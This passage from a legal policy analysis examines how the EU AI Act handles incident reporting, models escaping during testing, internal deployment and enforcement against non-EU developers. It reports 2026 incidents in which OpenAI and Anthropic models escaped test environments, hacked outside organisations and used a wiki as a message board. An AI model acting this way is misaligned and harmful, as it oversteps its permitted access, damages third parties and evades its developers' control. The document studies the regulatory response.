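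In the meantime, the Commission advises operators to start using the models they can already get, including open ones, to look for flaws. Open models are less capable than Mythos, but operators can run them on their own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off.

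## Do the rules cover a model that escapes while it is being tested?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations during the companies' own tests. The timing matters legally because the EU AI Act takes much of its structure from product law, which usually starts to apply when a company puts a product on the market. An agent can do damage before it is deployed, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act tacitly assumes models can be "meaningfully bounded at deployment".

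### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's most serious known incident occurred in July, when its models escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Stanciuc reports that Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

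Two other cases date from May but became public only in September. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents posted some 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, an openly editable website for German-speaking programmers. Cornelißen, who places the wiki in Graz, Austria, writes that the agents used it as a message board. Independent security researchers then reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm their claim and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, reports both the claim and the reply.

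| Incident | Date in 2026 | Who was affected | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and DSEwiki | May | A wiki for programmers | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | A software registry | None by 18 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | A platform for AI models and datasets | Yes |
| Anthropic | Summer | Three outside organisations | Unclear |

### What is a serious incident?

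Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible measures to correct them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Article 3(49) defines the term. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, it covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

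- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and Article 55 borrows it for models. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on the reporting duty for high-risk systems, but the guidance expressly excludes the duty for models. *Regulating AI Agents* classifies most agents as AI systems under the Act, so the mismatch may not matter much for them. A model that a developer has connected to tools for a hacking test would probably count as a system too.

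A bigger difficulty is that the list does not mention hacking, so a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. If a model copies a customer database, the exposure of personal data could breach EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If it copies only a company's source code, someone has to decide whether that is serious harm to property. A failed break-in causes none of the listed harms.

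### How quickly must a company report?

The Code of Practice is more specific than the Act. It treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate category and sets a deadline for each type of harm, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company | 5 days |
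| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company needs only reasonable suspicion, not proof, that its model was responsible. The Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) notes this for disruptions of infrastructure, and the Code treats the other harms the same way.

After the first report, the company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. Suppose Alder, the invented company from the earlier examples, learns on 1 March that its model has broken into a hospital's network and copied files. Its first report is due by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If Alder resolves the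 incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June, 120 days after it learned of the break-in.

The deadlines depend on what a company knows, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a clear way to report them. Even so, about four months passed between the events at RubyGems and the researchers' report.

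### What did OpenAI report?

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, but accounts conflict on whether it also reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, commenting on the wiki on 7 September, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Cornelißen, citing Reuters, takes this to be a report about the wiki. But Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack and not the wiki. The Brussels Times paraphrases Regnier without specifying which incident the report concerned, so he may have meant the Hugging Face hack.

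If OpenAI did report the wiki case, it may have done so late. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. According to Cornelißen, The Next Web found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

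The RubyGems case is clearer. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. If OpenAI first learned of the incident from the researchers on 11 September, and if it was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day reporting deadline was 16 September. If OpenAI's account is correct, there was no breach to report. But the company said only that it could not confirm the researchers' claim, which does not rule out a reasonable suspicion of a breach.

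Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The Act leaves room for that interpretation, and Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

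*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends that governments make companies report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. The EU does not require such investigations, or require developers to share what they learn with one another.

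The recommendation on near misses would close the gap for failed attacks. But it would need a threshold, because thousands of agents can produce many odd but harmless actions in a day, and the AI Office's safety unit is small. A rule limited to cases where a model left its test environment, or tried to enter someone else's computer system, would be easier to apply.

### The argument that testing is exempt

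Better reporting rules would help only if the Act applies to models being tested. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act doesn't cover testing because of its research exemption. In fact, several provisions are relevant, and some help OpenAI and Anthropic much more than others.

Article 2(8) is the provision most useful to the companies. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it is placed on the market or, for a system, put into service. Article 2 sets the scope of the whole Act, so this exclusion also limits Article 55. Article 3(63) likewise defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models should apply once a model is on the market.

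Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research ...". OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to rely on this exemption. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" limit it to models made only for science. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither.

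Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as work to develop a product or scale up its production. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, but not work to make the next commercial model train faster.

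The comparison has limits, some of which Pistillo acknowledges. Scientific research can be large, as the Large Hadron Collider shows. The term is also broad in EU data protection law, where it covers privately funded work and technological development. But even on a broad reading, a company that intends to sell a general-purpose model would find it difficult to claim that it trained the model solely for science. A hacking test that helps the company decide which safeguards the product needs looks like product-oriented testing. The companies' case therefore depends mainly on Article 2(8).

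That article's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy published by the data protection firm DATUREX. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that escapes from a simulated network was not supposed to be in the real world, so this exception probably does not apply. The Commission would have a better argument for applying it if the developer had deliberately given the model access to the live internet, but it would still have to show that the test concerned the system's intended purpose.

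### The argument that the Act covers development

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. This suggests that the duty begins before release, because the word "development" would otherwise add little. The notification rules support this reading, since a provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before the main training run starts. Lawmakers would probably not have required this if they had thought the Act irrelevant until release.

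Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and includes everything the developer later does to the model, before and after release. The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, requires companies to assess risks along the "entire model lifecycle".

None of this overrides Article 2(8). The guidelines and the Code do not bind the courts, and a company's promise under the Code cannot extend the scope of the Act. A court would have to interpret "development" in a way that preserves the exclusion for testing.

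One possible interpretation is that the duties apply from the day of release but also cover what happened before it. A company that sells a model would then have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks of developing it, including those that a test had exposed. The company would break the Act if it released the model without having dealt with the causes of an escape, but not merely because the escape happened. This interpretation gives effect to both articles and is probably the easiest for the Commission to defend. But if Alder's model escaped in March and went on sale in September, the Office might have no right to a report for six months.

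### Can internal use count as placing a model on the market?

Pistillo focuses on models that a company uses itself, and argues that the Act can cover many of them. The argument starts with AI systems, to which the Act applies when a provider sells them or *puts them into service*. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply "for own use in the Union". A coding assistant that Alder builds for its engineers in Munich would therefore fall within the Act as a system.

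This alone achieves little, because a coding assistant is not high-risk and has almost no duties under the Act. The duties that matter for a dangerous model are in Article 55, and for models Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo therefore relies on Recital 97, which says that a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. For serious work, companies usually connect a model to files, code and computing power, which turns it into a system. The model inside Alder's coding assistant would therefore count as being on the market, although no customer has used it.

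Recital 97 also helps the companies by exempting a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this in a footnote but gives it little weight in the argument. It is the Act's most direct statement about internal use, and it can support either side. A model that only tidies up Alder's meeting minutes is exempt. But one that writes much of the code for Alder's commercial models is arguably essential for a product, and one that screens job applicants affects their rights. The Commission's guidelines follow the same distinction and list some internal processes as examples of placing a model on the market.

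A more basic objection is that recitals explain a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo relies on this principle to reject a wider research exemption suggested by Recital 109. A company could use it against Recital 97 by arguing that a model never sold or supplied to anyone outside the company is not "on the market" in any ordinary sense. The Commission could reply that the recital only clarifies what the phrase means, which EU case law allows. Pistillo accepts that whether the Act covers internal use is an open question.

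Even this reading would not cover every escape, because Pistillo concludes that the Act excludes research and testing done before a company first uses a model internally. But the line between testing and use is often unclear. Anthropic reported that, late in training, it deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use and evaluation, with a growing number of staff using them. If a model like that escapes from a test while other engineers at the company are using it to write software, it is hard to argue that the company has not yet put it into service.

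### Applying the three readings

The arguments lead to three readings of the Act. On the *market reading*, the duties begin with release. On the *life-cycle reading*, they also cover the development of a model that the company plans to release. On the *internal-use reading*, using a model inside the company can count as placing it on the market. The table shows how each reading applies to an escape during a test at Alder.

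| The model that escapes | Market reading | Life-cycle reading | Internal-use reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model already on sale in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An unreleased successor | Exempt until release | Covered | Exempt in early tests, covered once staff in the EU use it for work |
| A model that Alder keeps for itself for good | Always exempt | Probably exempt | Covered, unless its work is purely internal, not essential for a product and affects nobody's rights |

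The exclusion for testing applies only to activity before release, so it does not cover a model already on sale. Alder would fail if it argued that the version under test had no safeguards and so was a different model from the one its customers use, because the Commission's guidelines treat later changes by the same developer as part of the model's life cycle. Whether the exclusion covers the 2026 escapes therefore depends largely on whether the models that escaped were already on sale. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which of the companies' model versions were available in the EU.

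How the rules treat an unreleased successor depends partly on how Alder made it. Suppose Alder's current model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If Alder trains it for another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, which is already on the market. If Alder instead trains a successor from scratch with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the result is a new model that is not yet on the market. On the market reading, Alder could breach the Act if the updated model escaped, but not if the new and probably more capable one did. It is hard to see a safety reason for treating them differently.

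The exemption is temporary, at least for a successor. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. More recently, METR found that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to a report that Pistillo cites. Whichever reading is right, Alder has to send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable before it puts the successor on the market.

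The duties may never apply to a model that Alder never releases. The life-cycle reading does not help much, because it extends the duties backwards from a release, and here there is none. Alder still has duties as the provider of its other models, but those duties do not cover this one.

### Models too dangerous to release

This last case could arise even though developers have a strong incentive to sell their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected partners, because it did not yet have good enough safeguards to offer the model to the general public. A developer could go further and share such a model with nobody. Pistillo notes that a company may use a model only internally for the model's entire lifetime, and that the models companies choose for internal work are often their most capable.

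Holding back a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, and the Code requires it if the risks are unacceptable. But on the market reading, the Act's duties would not apply to a model that Alder kept entirely internal because it considered the model too dangerous to sell. Alder would not have to assess the risk of losing control of that model, protect its parameters from theft or report an escape, though it would have these duties for the models it sold.

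Keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The models that hacked outside organisations in 2026 did so without any customer's involvement. A model used inside a company may also have access that the company would never give a customer, for instance to its source code, computing power or the systems that monitor other models. The Code addresses part of this problem by listing the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Companies are also expected to describe in their Model Reports how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate others. But a company that never plans to release a model may never have to write the report.

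The internal-use reading would bring many of these models within the Act, since a company that keeps a very powerful model to itself will presumably use it to improve its products. But it still leaves a gap. Suppose Alder uses a model only for an internal study that is not essential to any product, and the model breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The break-in affects the patients' rights, so Alder could no longer claim that nobody's rights were affected. But before then, it might have had no duty under the Act to assess the risk or guard against it.

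The main argument for the market reading is legal certainty. A company needs to know when its duties start, and the day of release is much easier to identify than the day a test turns into internal use. Researchers also need some freedom to study dangerous behaviour, and they cannot show in advance that every experimental model is safe. These are good reasons to exempt contained experiments, but much weaker reasons to exempt a model that has left the experiment and entered someone else's computers. Parliament and Council could settle the question by naming internal use in the Act, as California's law on advanced AI does. The Omnibus of July 2026 did not change the relevant articles on models.

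### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission's tone sharpened in September. On the day the researchers published their findings about RubyGems, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalls. A recall concerns a model's availability on the EU market, so it would have little effect on a model its developer had never released.

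The October requests for information concerned Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's model attacked. According to Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. By late November it had asked both companies for additional information. Uuk reports that the questions covered:

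- how many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission's question about numbers suggests that it did not assume it knew about every incident. Its question about changed practices fits the approach of looking back from a model's release, because what the companies learned from the escapes bears on whether they adequately assessed the models they now sell.

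On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December the Commission had not opened proceedings.

Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission would then have to defend some version of the life-cycle reading in court. OpenAI could also argue that it cannot be fined for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the article on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the events at DSEwiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face. This defence would not cover a failure that continued after that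 date, such as an inadequate risk assessment for a model still on sale or an incident that the company should have reported but had not.

The Commission could avoid most of these difficulties by bringing a narrower case. It could act on any incorrect answer to its requests, because both companies sell models in the EU and must answer correctly even if the Act does not cover the tests themselves. It could also limit the case to a model that was already on the market when it escaped. Either case would be easier to win but would leave open whether the Act applies to a model that its developer never intends to release.

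## How far can the rules reach beyond Europe?

Most of the companies that train the most advanced models are American or Chinese. Under Article 2(1), the AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls placing on the market the key concept for deciding when the Act applies. A provider that moves its staff or servers out of Europe is still covered if Europeans can buy its model. The rules generally do not apply to a company that offers its model to nobody in the EU, though it is disputed whether they cover internal use.

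The European Commission (2025) interprets "placing on the market" broadly in its guidelines, to include providing a model through a cloud service, a mobile app, a copy on a customer's own machines or a download from a public repository. A laboratory in Hangzhou that uploads a model for worldwide download in the course of business has therefore probably placed it on the EU market. It could argue that it never aimed the offer at Europeans. Under the EU's general guidance on product law, the signs of such targeting include the languages a seller uses and the means of payment it accepts, but these are not much help in judging who a free file is aimed at.

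### The representative in the EU

A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it releases a model. According to Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has written its technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years after the release and gives it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. The Office can also deal with the representative instead of the provider.

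If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the Office why. This is a lot to ask of a firm that depends on the provider's fees. A small law office can check whether a safety report exists, but it can hardly judge whether the tests in it were any good. Its resignation would also leave the Office without a contact in the EU just when it needed one. A representative that keeps quiet risks little under the Act, because Article 101 allows fines only against model providers.

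### What can the Commission collect or block?

Suppose a developer called Cedar, whose headquarters and servers are outside the EU, has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion. The Commission fines it the maximum of 3%, or €60 million, and Cedar refuses to pay. Under the EU treaties, national courts and bailiffs in every member state can enforce the fine. They could seize the €5 million in Cedar's European bank accounts and perhaps the €20 million that European customers owe it. The Commission cannot collect the other €35 million. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, and no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce them.

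Cedar will probably pay anyway if it wants to keep selling in Europe. The number of years of European profit that the maximum fine would consume is:

years = 0.03 ÷ (EU share of turnover × profit margin)

The fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company that makes a small share of its sales in the EU has the least reason to pay it. If Cedar makes 15% of its sales in the EU at a 20% profit margin, the fine equals one year of its European profit. If the EU accounts for only 0.25% of its sales, the fine equals 60 years of that profit, and Cedar would do better to leave the EU market.

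Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, shows how a firm with no EU business to lose can resist EU fines. The data protection authorities of France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no customers or offices in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. There is no public sign that it has paid any of these fines.

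An order to withdraw a model has a similar weakness, because only Cedar can switch off its own servers. If it refuses, the Commission has to work through companies that do have something to lose in Europe. EU product law lets authorities order restrictions on access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk. The AI Office could probably use this power against Cedar's chatbot, which is an AI system under its supervision, but the Act's articles on models contain no similar power. Some users would get around a block by using a VPN to appear to be in another country, but most businesses would not, because they need contracts, invoices and technical support.

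The Commission also cannot send inspectors into Cedar's offices abroad or compel its engineers to talk. It can fine Cedar for refusing to hand over documents, but again, Cedar might not pay.

### Companies that keep their products out of Europe

A company can avoid these rules by not selling its model in the EU, or by waiting until the law is clearer. Companies have released several well-known products in the EU late or not at all.

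| Product | What happened in the EU | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI-written search answers, May 2024 | Missing when Google launched them in the US | Google cited several laws |
| Upgrades to Meta's Llama models, June 2024 | Postponed | GDPR |
| A voice feature for OpenAI's ChatGPT, autumn 2024 | Arrived about four weeks late | Unclear |
| Apple's new Siri for iPhone and iPad, June 2026 | Withheld, with no date | Digital Markets Act |

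Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that requests from the Irish data protection authority hindered Meta's plan to train its model on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple claims that EU regulators rejected every proposal it made under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The AI Act was not the main obstacle in either case. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Google, Apple and Meta cited the AI Act among several laws, while many European policymakers suspected them of holding back products to make a political point.

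The best evidence on how common such delays are comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which found that 11% of 375 language models reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in the UK (Figueiredo, 2026). The main regulatory cause was the GDPR, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any models. The UK figure supports these findings, because Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet still had more than half as many delays.

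Two other figures often cited in this debate come from a survey by ACT, a trade group for small technology companies whose sponsors include Apple. Six in ten start-ups and small firms in the EU and UK reported delayed access to the most advanced models, and more than a third of developers there said they had to remove or weaken features to comply with regulation. The FII Institute (2026) repeats what appear to be the same results in an opinion piece against the EU's approach. The survey combines UK and EU firms, so it cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act. It also relies on companies' own accounts of their access, whereas GovAI looked at what developers released and when.

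GovAI found no publicly released model that a developer delayed or withheld from the EU in the first five months of 2026. It suggests this is because developers had expanded their legal departments and regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. The finding is encouraging for the Commission, but it is little evidence of how the AI Act's heavier duties affect releases, because the period ended two months before anyone could be fined for breaking them.

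### Models that arrive inside other products

A model can also reach Europe without its developer selling it there. Suppose Cedar supplies its model only to a software company in Toronto, which builds it into a customer service program and sells the program in Spain. The European Commission's guidelines treat Cedar's model as being on the EU market from that moment, and Cedar as its provider.

Cedar can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover both the model and products that others build on it. If the Toronto company ignores the exclusion and sells in Spain, it becomes the model's provider. It would then have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train, possibly without its parameters or training records. No small company could do this properly, so in practice the Toronto company would have to choose another model or stay out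 of Spain.

The wording of the exclusion matters. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, its licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that can process images. But it expressly allowed Europeans to use products that others had built on those versions. On the Commission's reading, this exclusion would probably be insufficient today, and Meta would remain the provider.

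*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for ways to comply with the wording of the AI Act but defeat its purpose. It suggests that a company could run its AI outside the EU and pass the results to a person who is also outside the EU, who then makes the decision that affects Europeans. The company could then argue that Europe received a human decision and not the output of an AI system. The paper offers this as a prediction and acknowledges that little avoidance of the Act had been documented by then. This approach would work better for a company that scores loan applications than for a developer with millions of customers, who expect the model itself to answer.

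### Open-weight models after a recall

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. If the model's licence is free and open-source, the Act exempts its provider from writing technical documentation, informing downstream companies and appointing a representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption if it allows only research or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. The provider also may not charge for the model, although it can ask users to verify their identity for safety reasons. Yew and colleagues had warned that companies could claim the exemption while withholding important parts of the model, because the Act does not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines,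 published a month later, removed part of this ambiguity.

No part of the open-source exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, therefore argues that Europe does not need a new law to deal with dangerous open models. CEPS describes the legal text correctly, but the difficulty arises after a model is released.

If the Commission orders the recall of a model that runs only on its maker's servers, the maker can comply within minutes. The maker of an open-weight model can delete its own download page and ask repositories to remove the model, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. Common licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, so it may not have the right to tell users to stop using those copies. The order binds only the provider, and a company that has only downloaded the model generally has no duties under the Act's chapter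 on models. A firm that fine-tunes its copy becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original.

A recall would still have some effect. Large companies and public bodies would probably stop using a model the Commission had declared dangerous, and new users would find it harder to obtain. But the people it is most important to reach, such as a gang that has already removed the model's safeguards, are the least likely to take notice.

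Controlling the risks of open-weight models depends almost entirely on the assessment before release. A provider that follows the Code of Practice has to consider whether the risks would be acceptable once it can no longer monitor users or correct mistakes. If a provider ignores the Act and releases the model, the Commission can only fine it afterwards. Such a release may also lower the security standard for other providers, because the Code exempts a model from its security rules when a more capable one is already free to download.

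According to CEPS, new capabilities reach open models about six months after they appear in the leading closed ones. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems. A formal case by the Commission would almost certainly take longer.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Chinese developers raise several of these problems at once, because many of their best models are open-weight and some of the companies have little presence in Europe. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not signed the Code of Practice. There is no public sign that the Commission has classified any of their models as posing systemic risk or opened a case against them. The unnamed recipients of its first requests for information may include Chinese developers.

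Their best-known models of 2025 may not even have heavier duties. All three use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which only some of the parameters process each piece of text, so the standard formula counts only the active ones. The developers' technical reports give the figures needed for a rough estimate.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated computation |
|---|---|---|---|
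| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

These estimates are between 30% and 48% of the 10^25 threshold. They leave out some later training and the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the true totals are higher, and newer models may well have exceeded the threshold. But on these estimates, the three models are not presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act, so the Commission would have to designate them on the basis of their capabilities or reach.

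If the three models fall below the systemic-risk threshold and their licences qualify as open-source, their makers do not need a representative in the EU. The makers' remaining duties, on copyright and training data, do not apply until August 2027 because they released all three models before 2 August 2025. A European hospital could therefore run one of these well-known models while the model's developer had, for now, no duties under the Act.

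DeepSeek's dealings with other European authorities give some idea of how a case might go. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked what the company did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. That June, the Berlin data protection commissioner, who could not easily enforce an order in China, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it. Yet DeepSeek seems to cooperate when a request is easy to meet. When Italy's competition authority complained that it did not warn users clearly enough about false answers, the company offered binding commitments, and the authority closed the case.

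The Commission could collect a large fine from Alibaba and threaten sales that matter to it. Alibaba has a cloud business in Germany and owns the shopping site AliExpress, which has tens of millions of European users and accepted binding commitments under the Digital Services Act in 2025. Moonshot, a much younger company, has far less in Europe to seize.

American cloud companies are another route for enforcing the rules. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model to their customers in January 2025. Hosting the model does not by itself make them its provider, but both have large European businesses and would be unlikely to keep selling a model in the EU that the Commission had ordered off the market. A company that downloads the parameters itself does not use such an intermediary.

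Chinese researchers and companies have commercial reasons to take EU law seriously. *EADC* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models comply with Chinese and European law, treats the EU's rules as a barrier to market entry that developers need to overcome. This fits the Cedar calculation, where the law has the most influence over companies that hope to earn money in Europe.

### Harm from a model that nobody sold in Europe

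A criminal in another country could attack a hospital in Lyon using a model that its maker has never offered in the EU. The Act would not have required the maker to assess that risk, because the model was not on the EU market.

*Regulating AI Agents* interprets the Act more broadly, as covering general-purpose models whose outputs people use in the EU. The text of Article 2(1)(c) is narrower and covers providers and deployers of AI *systems* outside the EU when the system's output is used in the EU. Lawmakers added this so that, for example, a European bank could not escape the rules by having a firm abroad score its customers. Recital 22 refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, which hardly fits a hacking attack the developer knew nothing about. Even if the provision did apply, it would impose the duties for systems, not the systemic-risk duties of Article 55, which apply to providers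 of models.

Under EU competition law, by contrast, the Commission can act against conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU, as the Court of Justice accepted in its 2017 *Intel* judgment. Lawmakers could write a similar test into the AI Act for models with systemic risk. This would close the legal gap and give the Commission a clear basis for questioning a developer whose model had attacked a European network, but it would not help the Commission collect a fine. A developer with no European sales would be in Clearview's position, and the Commission would have used its small staff's time on a decision it could not enforce.

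Europe can still defend itself against such a model, wherever the developer sells its products. It can prosecute the attackers if it catches them, freeze their assets under its sanctions for cyberattacks, and repair its software.

### Do companies follow EU rules everywhere?

The gaps would matter less if companies applied the EU's rules to all their models, even those sold in countries where EU law has no legal force. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the *Brussels effect*. Companies do not want to lose a large market, and often find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to make a separate version for each region.

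The theory depends on the product being hard to divide, as parts of an advanced model are. If Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, trains its model to refuse requests for help with hacking, the model will refuse them in Paris and Chicago alike, because its parameters are the same in both places. Nobody would pay for a second training run to give Americans a model that refuses less. Alder also learns something about the model it sells elsewhere from a safety test done for the AI Office. But it can easily vary the filters, the launch date and the information it publishes from country to country.

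The evidence on frontier models is mixed. The large American companies that signed the Code sell largely the same models worldwide. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state laws and international rules are converging on a common baseline that requires developers to have a safety framework, identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and publish some of what they do.

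Showing that the EU caused this is much harder. Several developers had written safety frameworks before the Act became law, and the experts who drafted the Code borrowed from them. California may have copied the EU, or both may have drawn on the companies' frameworks. The evidence for a Brussels effect would be stronger if a company had adopted a measure for the Code that it had previously rejected, then applied it worldwide. No public example stands out so far.

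The privacy policies of AI developers show more influence from the GDPR, an older EU law, than from the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still use the GDPR's vocabulary, even where it does not bind them, but that the AI Act had left only "faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence about safety testing, which would not normally appear in a privacy policy, and the study came out only months after the duties for models began. Still, the GDPR's example suggests that a Brussels effect can take years to develop.

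Meta, which refused to sign the Code, is the main counterexample among the large American companies. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) reports that Meta has at times divided its products by region, even though Europe provides about a quarter of its revenue.

Mei and Broyde object to Bradford's theory on other grounds. They accept that companies change their behaviour because of EU law, but deny that this shows any agreement with European values. Meta restructured its data systems after fines of more than €2.5 billion under the GDPR, and they think it was simply avoiding further penalties. For someone worried about a dangerous model, the motive matters little as long as the company does the tests, but it does affect how long the company will keep doing them. A company that complies to avoid fines will reconsider if fines turn out to be rare,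 or if its own government offers to protect it.

EU rules also spread through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt that supply European clients. A European bank that buys credit scores from a firm in Lagos needs documentation for its own compliance, so it may demand audits and test results in the contract, whether or not the Act applies to that firm directly. The study relies on legal analysis and invented business cases, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does. Large customers also mostly put this pressure on small suppliers, since a bank can insist on documents from a firm in Lagos much more easily than from OpenAI.

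### Pressure from Washington

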